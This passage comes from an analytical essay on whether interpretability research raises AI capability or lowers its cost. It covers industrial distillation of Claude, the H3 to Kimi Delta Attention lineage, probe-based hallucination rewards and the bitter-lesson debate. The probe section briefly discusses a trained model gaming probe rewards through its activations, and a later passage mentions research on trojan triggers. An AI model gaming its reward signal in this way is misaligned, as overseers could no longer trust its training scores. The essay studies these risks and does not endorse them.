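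This is the most direct evidence that knowledge of internals can improve distillation, but the method requires access to the teacher's internals, a known circuit that plausibly matters for the skill, and a student that already has a weak version of the skill, so that the parts can be matched up. A rival copying a closed model lacks that access. For most of the skills such a rival wants, such as writing large programs, nobody has found a circuit to copy either. The method also improves performance, which would lower costs only if a developer could reach the same score with less training or a smaller student.

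A small model trained to imitate a larger one can broadly keep its behaviour without copying its internal mechanisms. *Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) reports this for GPT-2 and DistilGPT2, a smaller model trained from it, and for other teacher-student pairs. The students reorganized, compressed or discarded parts of the teacher's mechanisms and often relied more heavily on fewer parts, which could make them less robust in unfamiliar situations. Someone who only wants a cheap copy of the behaviour can therefore get one without understanding how the original works.

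### How companies copy closed models

AI companies described several large campaigns to copy their models in 2026. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Computer Weekly reported that Google complained in the same month of a campaign that used over 100,000 prompts to try to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

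The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, were much larger. It named seven Chinese companies and gave these counts for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
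| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

According to Anthropic, the companies mainly wanted Claude's written reasoning and examples of it programming and using tools. Alibaba turned the reasoning into training data for three generations of its Qwen models. Zhipu also had Claude grade other models' outputs and write training tasks. This makes distillation hard to separate from reinforcement learning, because a strong model can supply the problems and scores as well as the answers.

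Anthropic says distillation can deliver capabilities for "a fraction of the cost" of independent development, but doesn't say what fraction. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have cost about $15 million at an assumed ten cents each. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, also reports shorter development times and lower spending. It calls DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

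There are reasons to be careful with these accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out months after R1. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* linked Moonshot AI to part of an attempt to extract hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models, but offered no hard evidence, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce called the US allegations groundless and distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026).

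People also disagree about how much distillation contributed to the resulting models. The US agencies call it the core of these companies' strategy, and say that Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that copying can explain only a relatively small part of the ability of a model this strong. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents*, thinks that distillation from Claude clearly contributed to K3's ability but accounts for nowhere near all of it. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* notes that K3 came close to the best Western models on popular benchmarks but lagged in cybersecurity and mathematics, which could be a sign of distillation. These uneven results could have other causes, so they don't settle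 how much Moonshot AI saved by distilling.

The copying that Anthropic describes used prompts, answers and written reasoning. The companies did not have access to Claude's activations or weights. Anthropic's countermeasures therefore focus on text. For example, Claude now summarizes its reasoning so that stolen transcripts are less useful for training. Withholding interpretability papers would not have stopped any of these campaigns.

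Interpretability might still have helped indirectly, by suggesting which examples of reasoning to collect or by suggesting that a base model needs only light training. But companies can learn both things from ordinary experiments. Venhoff and colleagues cite an experiment in which reinforcement learning on a single well-chosen example markedly improved a model's reasoning.

The developer of a closed model is better placed to use interpretability because it has access to the teacher's internals and already distils its own models into cheaper versions for customers. If circuit distillation worked at that scale, the first savings would probably go to the companies with the strongest models.

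## Findings said to raise peak capability

People credit some interpretability findings with helping to build better models, not only cheaper ones. The most debated example in 2023 was H3, a language model design that its developers based partly on research into induction heads.

### From induction heads to a test

Induction heads continue patterns that appeared earlier in a text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* hypothesized that they account for most in-context learning, which is a language model's ability to predict a text better as it reads more of it and to pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. The hypothesis includes looser induction heads that match similar tokens as well as identical ones.

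The evidence came from 34 transformers. Early in training, every model with more than one layer went through a phase in which induction heads formed and in-context learning improved sharply. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted to match. Switching off the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models the evidence was mostly correlational, and the paper described its whole case as preliminary and indirect.

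Engineers could use the hypothesis even if it was only roughly right. If much of a model's skill depends on finding an earlier token and copying the one that followed it, then any replacement for attention that uses less compute has to be able to do this too. Engineers can test for this ability in a tiny model before training a large one.

### H3

Attention takes a lot of computation on long texts because it compares each token with all the earlier ones. The computation grows with the square of the number of tokens, so going from 1,024 tokens to 8,192 multiplies it by 64.

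A state space model avoids these comparisons. It keeps a running summary of the text, called the state, which always has the same size. At each token i, it computes

xᵢ = A xᵢ₋₁ + B uᵢ and yᵢ = C xᵢ + D uᵢ,

where u is the input, x is the state, y is the output, and the model learns A, B, C and D in training. To write the next token, the model needs only the latest state, not a cache of everything before it. During training the whole text is available in advance, so the software can compute all the outputs together with a Fourier transform, at a cost that grows with n log n. Going from 1,024 tokens to 8,192 then multiplies the work by about 10.

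State space models were good at audio but worse than transformers at language. To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (*Hungry Hungry Hippos*, 2022) gave small models two tests that they connected to the work on induction heads. In the first, a special marker appears in a sequence of random tokens and again at the end, and the model has to produce the token that followed the marker the first time. The second, associative recall, uses pairs. After "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", the right answer is 2.

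Two existing state space designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces, did badly on the first test and imperfectly on the second. Fu and colleagues concluded that these designs lacked the ability to remember a token that came after a particular event and the ability to compare tokens across the text, so they built H3 to have both.

H3 contains two state space models with multiplications between them. The first keeps the most recent tokens in its state and shifts each one by a place at every step, so it still holds the "a" when the model reads the 2 that follows. A multiplication then passes the 2 on only if the previous token was "a". The second state space model stores the 2 for the rest of the text, and another multiplication outputs it when "a" appears again. The shift does much the same job as the earlier head in an induction pair.

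The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the two tests, then the perplexity (lower is better) of models with about 125 million weights on ordinary web text.

| | S4D | Gated State Spaces | H3 | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction test (guessing gets 5%) | 35.6 | 6.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Associative recall (guessing gets 25%) | 86.0 | 78.0 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Perplexity | 24.9 | 24.0 | 21.0 | 20.6 |
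| Perplexity with two attention layers added | not reported | 19.8 | 19.6 | – |

H3 alone reduced the gap to the transformer from 3.4 points to 0.4, and a hybrid that kept two attention layers beat the transformer by 1.0 points. Fu and colleagues then trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion weights. The largest had a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, a large text dataset, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size.

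This was a better small model, but it did not raise peak capability, because GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, had been around for more than two years. A gain at 2.7 billion weights might have carried over to that size, but nobody had shown that it would.

The speedup was much better established. A hybrid with 1.3 billion weights generated text about 1.5 times as fast as a transformer when the prompt had 512 tokens, and 2.4 times as fast when it had 1,536. The advantage grows with length because attention needs more computation on longer texts. Part of the speedup came from FlashConv, a faster way to run the Fourier transform on a chip, and induction heads played no part in its design. Before FlashConv, state space models did fewer calculations than transformers on long texts but ran more slowly because they used the hardware inefficiently.

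H3's developers demonstrated a way to process long inputs with less compute. People called it a capability advance in 2023 largely because of the prospect of longer texts. A model that can read a whole codebase may solve problems that a model limited to a few files can't, and in that way a compute saving can raise peak capability. But H3's main language results were on standard benchmarks with short texts, so they didn't test this possibility.

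### Hyena, Based and the problem of recall

Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Hyena Hierarchy*, generalised H3 and tried to do without attention entirely. Hyena alternates multiplications with convolutions that span the whole text. H3 is the special case with two rounds of these operations, and Gated State Spaces is the case with one. They chose between designs using test tasks they described as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", which they made harder with longer sequences and more possible tokens.

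Hyena, with 335 million weights, matched a transformer's perplexity on texts of about 2,000 tokens using 20% less computation in training. Its layers ran twice as fast as well-optimised attention at 8,000 tokens and 100 times as fast at 64,000. Of these results, only the training saving could raise peak capability, since a developer could use it to train a bigger model. In the earlier example with two budgets, where a fourfold gain in efficiency added about six points, the 20% saving would add only about one. The language models Poli and colleagues tested all had fewer than a billion weights.

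Later tests revealed a weakness in designs of this type. *Zoology* (2023), from the same Stanford group as H3, trained 17 models and found that the best designs based on convolutions and multiplications had a perplexity up to 2.1 points worse than attention models. Failures to recall something from earlier in the text explained 82% of the gap. An attention model with 70 million weights did better on this kind of recall than a convolution model with 1.4 billion.

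The original associative recall test was too easy because it required the model to recall one item per sequence, whereas real text can require many. *Zoology* therefore introduced multi-query associative recall (MQAR), in which the model reads pairs such as "A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2" and then has to give the values for A, C, F, E and B.

Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* that any model that reads text in order needs a state whose size in bits grows at least in proportion to the length of the text to solve MQAR. If the state has a fixed size, some texts will contain more than the model can remember.

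Their own design, Based, is a compromise that combines exact attention over a window of 64 tokens with linear attention, which approximates attention over the rest of the text using a fixed-size state. They compared it with a strong transformer and Mamba, a newer state space model. All three had about 1.3 billion weights and the same training data.

| | Transformer | Based | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
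| Perplexity on the Pile | 7.26 | 7.43 | 7.48 |
| Tokens generated per millisecond | 0.99 | 24.28 | 25.69 |
| Common-sense questions, average accuracy (%) | 47.6 | 46.7 | 46.8 |
| Finding facts in documents (the FDA test), accuracy (%) | 73.2 | 24.4 | 12.9 |

The Based model was about 24 times as fast as the transformer, though only about twice as fast in a comparison of models with 360 million weights. It did nearly as well on short questions but found facts in documents only a third as often. Finding facts is much of what people want from a model that can read long texts, and for that work Based was not a faster way to get the same results.

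H3 did even worse. In the tests at 360 million weights, it found 0.6% of the facts, compared with 58% for the transformer. Its perplexity was 10.60 against the transformer's 8.39, a gap of 2.21 points, up from 0.4 in 2022. The two gaps aren't strictly comparable, because the training data and the baseline transformer were different, but H3 without attention layers no longer looked competitive with the transformer.

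### What leading models kept

By 2026, the H3 layer was mostly of historical interest. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of state space models, credits H3 as the first to close most of the gap with attention in language modeling. Within about a year of H3, Mamba had replaced its fixed state updates with updates that depend on the input.

Leading open-weight models did adopt the broader idea of using a fixed-size memory in most layers and full attention in a few. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Moonshot AI's test of the idea in a model with 48 billion weights, 3 billion of them active for any one token. Three of every four layers use a kind of linear attention called Kimi Delta Attention, and the fourth uses full attention.

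Each head of a linear layer stores its memory in a table of 128 × 128 numbers, or 16,384 in total, however long the text is. An ordinary attention head of the same width stores 256 numbers per token, so its memory is larger than the table after 64 tokens. Past that point, the linear head has to fit more and more information into the same space.

Plain linear attention adds each new value to whatever the table already holds. If the table returns 3 for "a" and the text now pairs "a" with 5, a later lookup gives 8. Kimi Delta Attention is named for the delta rule, which first looks up what the table returns and adds only the difference, here 2, so that a later lookup gives 5. It also lets old contents fade, at a separate rate for each feature.

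With the same training recipe, the mixed model beat full attention on all the tasks the team evaluated. It also used up to 75% less KV cache and generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context. *Kimi Linear* also reports tests on smaller models, where the mixture had a perplexity of 5.65, compared with 5.77 for full attention alone (lower is better). Using one full-attention layer in eight gave 5.70, and one in sixteen gave 5.82. So the mixture slightly improved quality and also made long texts much cheaper to process.

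Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, describes it as essentially a larger production version of Kimi Linear. It has 2.8 trillion weights, and 69 of its 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention. K3.1 Pro, released in November, keeps those 69 layers but replaces full attention in the other 24 with sparse attention that reads at most 2,048 selected tokens at a time. Raschka sees most of the new components in K3 as ways to make inference more efficient.

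Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash also uses Kimi Delta Attention, and *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) lists NVIDIA among the companies that mix linear layers with a few layers of full attention. The paper also cites earlier findings that linear attention is faster than full attention only from about 8,000 tokens. According to *Not All Attention Is Equal*, a survey from August 2026, linear attention's limited ability to pick out exact tokens has held back its use in products, for example in code completion. K3 does well at programming with full attention in only a quarter of its layers, so this objection seems to apply mainly to models with no full attention.

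In its announcement of K3, Kimi (2026), Moonshot's model brand, reported an improvement in scaling efficiency of about 2.5 times over its predecessor, K2. Moonshot used this large gain to build a stronger model, so the gain raised what one developer could achieve. But the figure combines the effects of the new linear attention, new connections between layers, a sparser mixture of experts, and better data and training. Nobody outside the company can tell how much came from linear attention. By Kimi's own account, K3 also trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it moved Moonshot closer to peak AI capability without raising that peak.

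The announcement does not mention interpretability. The link in *Kimi Linear* is indirect. The team tested its new layer on MQAR, among other tasks, and gave the test's close correlation with language performance as a reason. *MDN* (2026), which proposes a competing layer, describes Kimi Delta Attention as specifically optimised for associative recall. MQAR has long outlasted the layer it first helped to design, and researchers were still using it in November 2026. That month, *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) reported that ordinary attention solved all the paper's versions of MQAR, while several kinds of linear attention levelled off at similar numbers of recalled pairs.

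### Inspiration and cause

There is therefore documented influence from induction heads to the H3 tests, then to MQAR, and then to a layer in one of the strongest open-weight models. Citations can't show whether interpretability caused the advance or whether it would have happened anyway, because researchers also cite work to make an idea they already had look well motivated.

In the H3 paper, Gated State Spaces hardly beat guessing on the induction test, yet adding two attention layers lowered its perplexity by 4.2 points, to 19.8. Presumably the attention layers did the recalling. Replacing Gated State Spaces with H3 in the hybrid lowered perplexity by another 0.2, to 19.6. The industry adopted hybrids, and H3, the layer that came out of the induction tests, made little difference in a hybrid. The developers of Gated State Spaces had already tried mixing the two kinds of layer before H3.

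The tests also had other origins. Fu and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Ba, Hinton and colleagues for associative recall, six years before the paper on induction heads. The delta rule comes from a separate line of work on networks that update their own memory as they read. *Zoology* diagnoses the recall gap carefully, but it could find the gap by comparing how well models predicted different tokens, which doesn't require looking inside them.

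However, Fu and colleagues say that the tests motivated their design, and the pure H3 model was three points better than Gated State Spaces. Interpretability gave them a reason to think that a toy task about copying tokens mattered for language. Without that reason, they might have spent months on other explanations. Research on induction heads most likely sped up work that was already under way, by an amount nobody can measure, and hybrid models would probably exist today without it.

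### Training guided by a model's internals

In *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026), the interpretability company Goodfire set out a programme for using interpretability in training, which it calls intentional design. In ordinary training, a model learns everything it can from each example. If it trains on mathematics solutions written in pirate slang, it gets better at mathematics and also starts talking like a pirate. Goodfire proposes to use features from a sparse autoencoder to split each training update into labelled parts, then keep the parts for mathematics and drop those for slang.

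This is harder than it sounds. Simply deleting the "pirate" part of each update fails, because the model finds another way to learn the same thing. Goodfire says that other algorithms work, but that its current ones can shape only fairly simple behaviours. It expects most of the early benefit to come after the first stage of training, once a model has already formed most of its internal structure. It also predicts a dramatically better return on computing power. If that came true for a leading model it would raise the peak, but the essay presents it as an expectation and gives no measurements. (Goodfire argues that all this is compatible with Sutton's lesson, too.)

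The best evidence so far is an experiment on hallucinations, the false statements that models make with apparent confidence. In reinforcement learning, a program can score a mathematics answer cheaply, but to score the facts in a long essay, somebody has to look them up. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, replaced most of this checking with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations. They used Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, and proceeded as follows:

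1. Gemma answered questions from a set of about 20,000 on subjects such as law, biology and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, picked out the factual claims and checked them with web searches. The researchers used these labels to train one probe to locate claims and another to estimate how likely each claim was to be false.
2. When the second probe flagged a claim, the model in training had to decide whether to keep, retract or correct it, and then write the retraction or correction.
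3. Two further probes estimated whether the retraction or correction had solved the problem. The reward was this estimate multiplied by marks for being readable and on topic.

If the reward probes read the activations of the model being trained, that model could learn to produce activations that score well without writing anything more accurate. Prasad and colleagues therefore ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it read the text from the model being trained, so that model could raise its score only by writing different text. After training, the probes still worked about as well on the trained model as on the frozen copy, though Prasad and colleagues accept that longer training might change this.

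The whole system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma. The trained model alone accounts for only 10 points of this reduction, and corrections and retractions of false claims account for another 13. The remaining 35 came from inserting those corrections and retractions while the model was writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The system wrote 32 versions of each correction or retraction and used the probes to choose between them. The original Gemma, with no extra training, produced roughly 31% fewer hallucinations when the probes flagged its claims and it inserted its own corrections, so around half of the benefit came from monitoring the model rather than training it.

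The probes also missed 44% of the trained model's hallucinations. Of the 56% they caught, the model corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the other 42%.

Computing the rewards with probes cost about $3,818 over the first 300 training steps. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, or 90 times as much. This compares only the cost of scoring, and a model trained on Gemini's own scores might have turned out better. The probes also relied on labels from Gemini.

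A simpler alternative is to have Gemma grade its own corrections in writing. The researchers compared the two methods at choosing the best of 256 attempts, and the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than Gemma's. Gemma's activations evidently contain information about which corrections are good that its written grades don't reflect. An ordinary text-based method would have missed this information, so interpretability is more likely to have been necessary here than with H3.

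Even so, this improved reliability and reduced cost but did not raise peak capability. Scores on ten standard benchmarks barely changed. For example, MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, and GPQA, a set of hard science questions, rose from 26.3% to 27.3%. Gemma 3 12B is a small model, and it learned from a stronger model's judgements. Anyone with a model's weights can use the published method, including the developers of the strongest closed models.

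Those developers are also the ones who could use it to raise peak capability. Reinforcement learning has worked best where a program can check the answer. If probes made it affordable to score factual accuracy or the quality of an argument, a developer could train on a much wider range of work. A leading company has no stronger model to supply the labels, but web searches and human experts could supply some of them. This seems the most plausible way for interpretability to raise peak capability, but the published evidence covers one behaviour in one small model and comes from a company with an interest in the result.

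### Position encodings, register tokens and other examples

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) lists improvements he credits to the field, including H3 and Based. Some of his other examples have a different history.

One such finding concerns position encodings, which transformers usually need because attention alone does not track word order. Early models had a separate encoding for each absolute position, which worked poorly on texts longer than those seen in training. Potts writes that careful study of transformers and their learned representations led to better encodings, which helped make today's very long context windows possible. Longer contexts have let models do work they could not do before, so judged by its effects, this is a stronger candidate than H3 for a finding that raised peak capability.

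The claim that interpretability research led to these schemes is weaker. Potts calls this research interpretability "in a broad sense" and doesn't say which study of a model's internals led to which scheme. An engineer could also have noticed that models failed on longer texts and tried alternatives until one worked. The successful schemes may not be permanent. Kimi K3 has no explicit position encodings and relies on its linear layers to track order. In the team's earlier tests with Kimi Linear, leaving the encodings out of the full-attention layers gave similar scores on short texts and better ones on long texts.

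Register tokens are blank tokens that engineers add to the input of a vision transformer, a transformer that processes images. Researchers had noticed that these models used unimportant background patches as scratch space, which produced unusually large activations there. This observation led directly to the fix. Registers give the model somewhere else to put this information, much as a built-in sink does for a language model's spare attention. Potts says that registers improved vision transformers but gives no figures, and better image features do not amount to a higher peak in language models.

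Potts's oldest example fits the definition best. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to see which parts of an image a network was responding to, and used it to find a classifier that set a new record on ImageNet, then the main test of image recognition. By Potts's account, this advanced the frontier, at least on one benchmark. Interpretability can therefore raise peak capability, though it did so here when the best networks were small enough for a couple of researchers to inspect and retrain.

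No comparable public example exists for the strongest language models of 2026. Neither Potts nor Goodfire names a leading closed model that interpretability made more capable, although both were arguing that the field is useful and an example would have helped their case. Potts also gives a counterexample. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, OpenAI found the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the training and the instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used an analysis of the model's internals. The companies that build the strongest models publish little about how they do it, so interpretability could have contributed in ways they haven't disclosed.

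## What the bitter lesson reply does and does not answer

There is no public example at the frontier, as people who make the bitter lesson reply expected, and the record so far mostly supports them. But they usually make the reply in a sentence or two in a forum discussion, and how much it covers depends on what they meant by capability.

### The argument and its yardstick

Lawrence Chan's comment about H3 is the fullest version. He was answering a post that presented H3 as a real example of spillover. Other researchers had also credited interpretability with capability advances, he wrote, but as far as he knew "none of them have contributed to state-of-the-art models". He doubted in particular that any had persisted with scaling, meaning that it kept its advantage as models grew. He then offered Sutton's lesson, in brackets, as the explanation. Written out in full, the argument has three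 premises and a conclusion:

1. People have credited interpretability with several capability advances, and none of these reached the best models or kept its advantage as models grew.
2. This happened because the advances built additional structure into neural networks, and general methods with more computing power overtake almost all such structure.
3. Future advances from interpretability will also consist of additional structure.
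4. Interpretability will therefore add little to capability.

Chan never stated the premise about future advances, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. He thought that because so few advances last, we learn very little from each failure, and a single success could have a very large effect. He didn't think it was right to publish everything, and he didn't think anyone should change their mind much in either direction because of H3. People who cite the lesson as a general reassurance are claiming more than he did.

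Another participant asked which built-in structures, apart from attention, were exceptions to the bitter lesson. The answer was residual connections (which add a layer's results to its input instead of replacing it), better position encodings and layer normalization. These contain no knowledge of language but help a network learn, whereas the chess programmers' rules specified what the program should conclude. So "additional structure" covers both aids to learning and hand-written conclusions, and the lesson is convincing only about the second.

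A separate exchange in May 2023 led to a similar conclusion without appealing to Sutton. *Request* (2023), a short post by Nate Soares, asked people to stop advancing AI capabilities. A commenter objected that capability and alignment research can't be neatly separated, because a successful interpretability tool is also a debugging tool. Computer graphics engineers have detailed tools for inspecting each stage of their programs, and the commenter found it absurd that people often build complex neural networks without anything similar.

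Someone else asked for one example of a substantial state-of-the-art advance that interpretability had decisively influenced, and wrote that the field had "pretty much zero capabilities externalities" (side effects on capability). This was probably Dan H, a machine learning researcher who also wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that interpretability had not affected general capabilities so far, and took this as evidence that it advances safety without advancing capability.

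Another commenter offered Hyena as an example because it might allow much longer contexts. But Poli and colleagues had tested it only in language models with fewer than a billion weights, so it was not a state-of-the-art advance.

Both versions of the reply are about capability at the frontier, so a finding that halved the price of last year's best model would not count as a contribution, however widely people used it.

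The person who asked for an example also suggested that researchers could settle such disputes by recording a model's scores on general tests and safety tests, and seeing which scores an intervention changes. Dan H gives the example of research on trojans, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model. This research improves our understanding of trojans but doesn't seem to make models better at coding.

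Measuring is much better than guessing, but general test scores are the wrong measure for cost. SmoothQuant halved the number of chips that OPT-175B needed and lowered its accuracy by half a point, so by test scores alone it slightly reduced capability. Test scores would also miss the savings from Prasad and colleagues' probes, which they estimate made scoring 90 times cheaper while Gemma's benchmark scores barely changed. Measuring the cost per task as well would reveal both savings.

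### How people put the worry

The people who worried about spillover mostly used the same measure. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares wrote about "the capabilities frontier". He aimed *Request* at people who advance that frontier directly and on purpose, and exempted alignment researchers who sometimes advance it as a side effect they regret.

A job seeker in the same discussion asked whether the request covered front-end work at OpenAI or a job at a hedge fund that invests in AI. One person suggested working on applications of existing AI, because they thought the danger came from advancing the frontier rather than from making products, but advised against front-end work for a company that is advancing capabilities. On this view, making an existing capability more useful is the safe alternative. So few people had raised the worry about cheap capability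 that it would be unfair to blame Chan for missing it.

Two people did mention cost. One was the commenter under Hobbhahn and Chan's post who worried about quantization. The commenter used it as an example in a larger argument about "slack", the margin of understanding that interpretability gives people over the systems they have built. In this argument, somebody uses the new understanding to improve the architecture, scale it up or run it faster, and the result is a more complicated network that nobody understands. The commenter saw cheaper inference as a problem because it would help people move on to that next network.

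The other, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, counted as dangerous any project that makes powerful models easier or more efficient to train, again because dangerous capabilities would develop sooner. It compared this to making every GPU on Earth ten times as fast. The essay came closer to describing the access effect when it warned that publishing interpretability results would spread the problem from a few trusted labs to all the others.

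Even the people who mentioned cost were mostly thinking about peak capability, since they expected developers to reinvest the savings. Hardly anyone in these discussions asked what happens if peak capability stays the same and many more people can afford last year's best model.

### Does a saving compete with scale?

In Sutton's examples, human knowledge and computing power were rival ways to get the same result, so the knowledge became less useful as computing got cheaper.

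Some uses of interpretability would fail in the same way. Suppose engineers find a mechanism in a small model and build it into a larger one by hand. At a training budget of $10 million, this makes training four times as efficient. At $100 million the gain is twofold, and at $1 billion it disappears, because an ordinary model of that size learns something as good by itself. In the earlier formula, where performance is 10 log₁₀(E × C), the mechanism adds six points, then three, then none.

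Chan was right about H3. It is the closest real case, since it made little difference in a hybrid with ordinary attention and Mamba soon overtook it.

A general saving in computation doesn't lose its value in this way. In the example with two budgets, the fourfold gain added the same six points at both because it multiplied computing power rather than substituting for it. Sutton's explanation begins with the falling cost of computation, and a finding that gets the same result from half the computation has much the same effect as a chip at half the price. The lesson gives no reason to think that more scale would make such a finding useless.

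Several findings about running and shrinking models became more valuable with scale. The work on outliers mattered most for big models, and methods that shrink the KV cache save more memory as documents get longer. But the gains in Sanderson and colleagues' small experiments diminished, which suggests that not every saving holds up at scale. Researchers therefore have to measure each time whether a saving multiplies the gains from scale.

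The bitter lesson does explain why the methods don't last. LLM.int8() had to locate the outliers, and the later QuaRot didn't need to, which looks a lot like Sutton's pattern of a general method replacing one that relied on a specific discovery. But when a better compression method comes along, the price of running a model falls further. And anyone who ran OPT-66B on four gaming cards in 2022 was able to use that model then, whatever happened to the method afterwards.

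Potts rejects the premise that changes based on interpretability must be highly customised. His example is position encodings. He says that researchers improved them without building in human knowledge, and that scaling up the old scheme would not have worked. His logical point holds even if interpretability contributed little to that improvement, because working out which part of a model is failing and why takes human insight, but the repair can be completely general. Position encodings were also on the list of exceptions to the bitter lesson.

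Potts was defending interpretability against critics who call it useless and cite the bitter lesson against it. In the safety debate, people cite the same lesson as reassurance. If Potts is right, interpretability is more useful than its critics think, which also strengthens the worry about capability spillover.

Thomas McGrath, who wrote Goodfire's essay on intentional design, claims to be on "the right side of the Bitter Lesson". Goodfire plans to put more computation into training itself, although McGrath says people often assume it wants to write networks by hand or build in human rules of thumb. He says Goodfire wants to get more out of the computing power that developers add and isn't trying to avoid scaling.

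A sceptic could answer that somebody still has to decide what the model should learn, and that human preconceptions enter through those decisions. I don't expect argument to settle this. If Goodfire's methods improve a large model as much as a small one, McGrath is right, but Goodfire has published no such comparison.

### What the record can show

The track record was the stronger part of the reply in 2023, but it has become weaker since. Work on attention sinks influenced OpenAI's gpt-oss models, and work on induction heads indirectly influenced a layer in Kimi K3. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so the layer has persisted with scaling. Interpretability was only a partial influence in both cases, and neither model raised peak capability. But Chan's claim that "none of them have contributed" now needs more qualification than it did when he wrote it.

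Even if every past attempt had failed, later ones could still have a real chance of success. Suppose that twenty designs inspired by interpretability had all failed to improve the best models. If each had a 14% chance of success, twenty failures in a row would still happen about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). So twenty failures can't rule out a success rate of one in ten, which supports Chan's caution.

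The calculation also assumes that the chance of success stays the same. That may be wrong if, as Hobbhahn and Chan suggested, the tools were too weak to help anyone yet. Lucius Bushnaq expected them to start helping because engineers had found current architectures mostly by "not-very-educated guesswork", and he saw little sign that these architectures were near the limit of what the hardware and data allow. Soares similarly thought that if the field ever succeeded enough to matter for safety, it would start finding serious capability improvements first. He would predict years without a major advance while the field is young, so such years are not evidence against his forecast.

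A commenter under Soares's post on interpretability, drawing on a conversation with Oliver Habryka and others, added an economic reason why developers may start looking to interpretability for ideas. The commenter argued that most advances other than scale had come from trial and error, which costs more as models get larger. Barnett's catalogue of innovations weakens this argument, because about half of them would have been possible with only eight modern chips. Cheap trials are still available, although the results may not carry over to the largest models.

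Asking for a single decisive example could also overlook help that was never published. If interpretability helps mainly as a debugging tool, an engineer might use it to find and fix a fault in a training run and never write it up. A search through published papers would therefore find new architectures like H3 much more easily than this everyday help. This doesn't show that the debugging claim is true, and its supporters gave no example either.

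Some participants thought that if interpretability is too weak to improve models, we shouldn't expect it to make them safe either. This is a fair objection to anyone who argues only that the tools are weak, but it has less force against the bitter lesson. A tool that detects deception in a finished model doesn't have to outperform scaling, so it could be useful for safety even if every architecture based on interpretability failed.

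### Extending the reply to cost

A defender of the reply could accept that savings multiply scale and still argue that they don't matter much, because prices are falling so quickly that whatever interpretability makes affordable this year would soon have been affordable without it.

In a comment on Soares's post on interpretability, 1a3orn came close to this by treating spillover as a change in timing. 1a3orn thought a world where capabilities arrive six months sooner, but everyone has and uses good tools for looking inside their models, seemed better than a world six months slower without the tools.

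We can work out how large a saving would produce a shift like that. Suppose the cost of a fixed capability starts at C₀ and halves every D months. After t months it is

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/D).

Somebody with a budget of B can afford the capability when C(t) falls to B, which takes D × log₂(C₀/B) months. A finding that makes everything k times cheaper replaces C₀ with C₀/k. The wait is then shorter by

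D × log₂(k) months.

In the earlier example with two developers, one skill cost $32 million and the small company had $10 million. If D is 6, the company has to wait about ten months. A twofold saving shortens the wait by six months, to four, and a 1.2-fold saving shortens it by about 1.6 months. The reduction doesn't depend on C₀ or B, so it is the same for any buyer who would otherwise wait at least that long.

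The right value of D is uncertain. Epoch AI estimated the yearly gain in efficiency at about threefold, Amodei at about fourfold, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute at about twentyfold for catch-up progress. The table converts each rate into a halving time and gives the gain in months.

| Yearly fall in cost | Halving time (months) | Gain from a 1.2-fold saving | Gain from a twofold saving | Gain from a fourfold saving |
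|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 7.6 | 2.0 | 7.6 | 15.1 |
| Fourfold | 6.0 | 1.6 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| Twentyfold | 2.8 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 5.6 |

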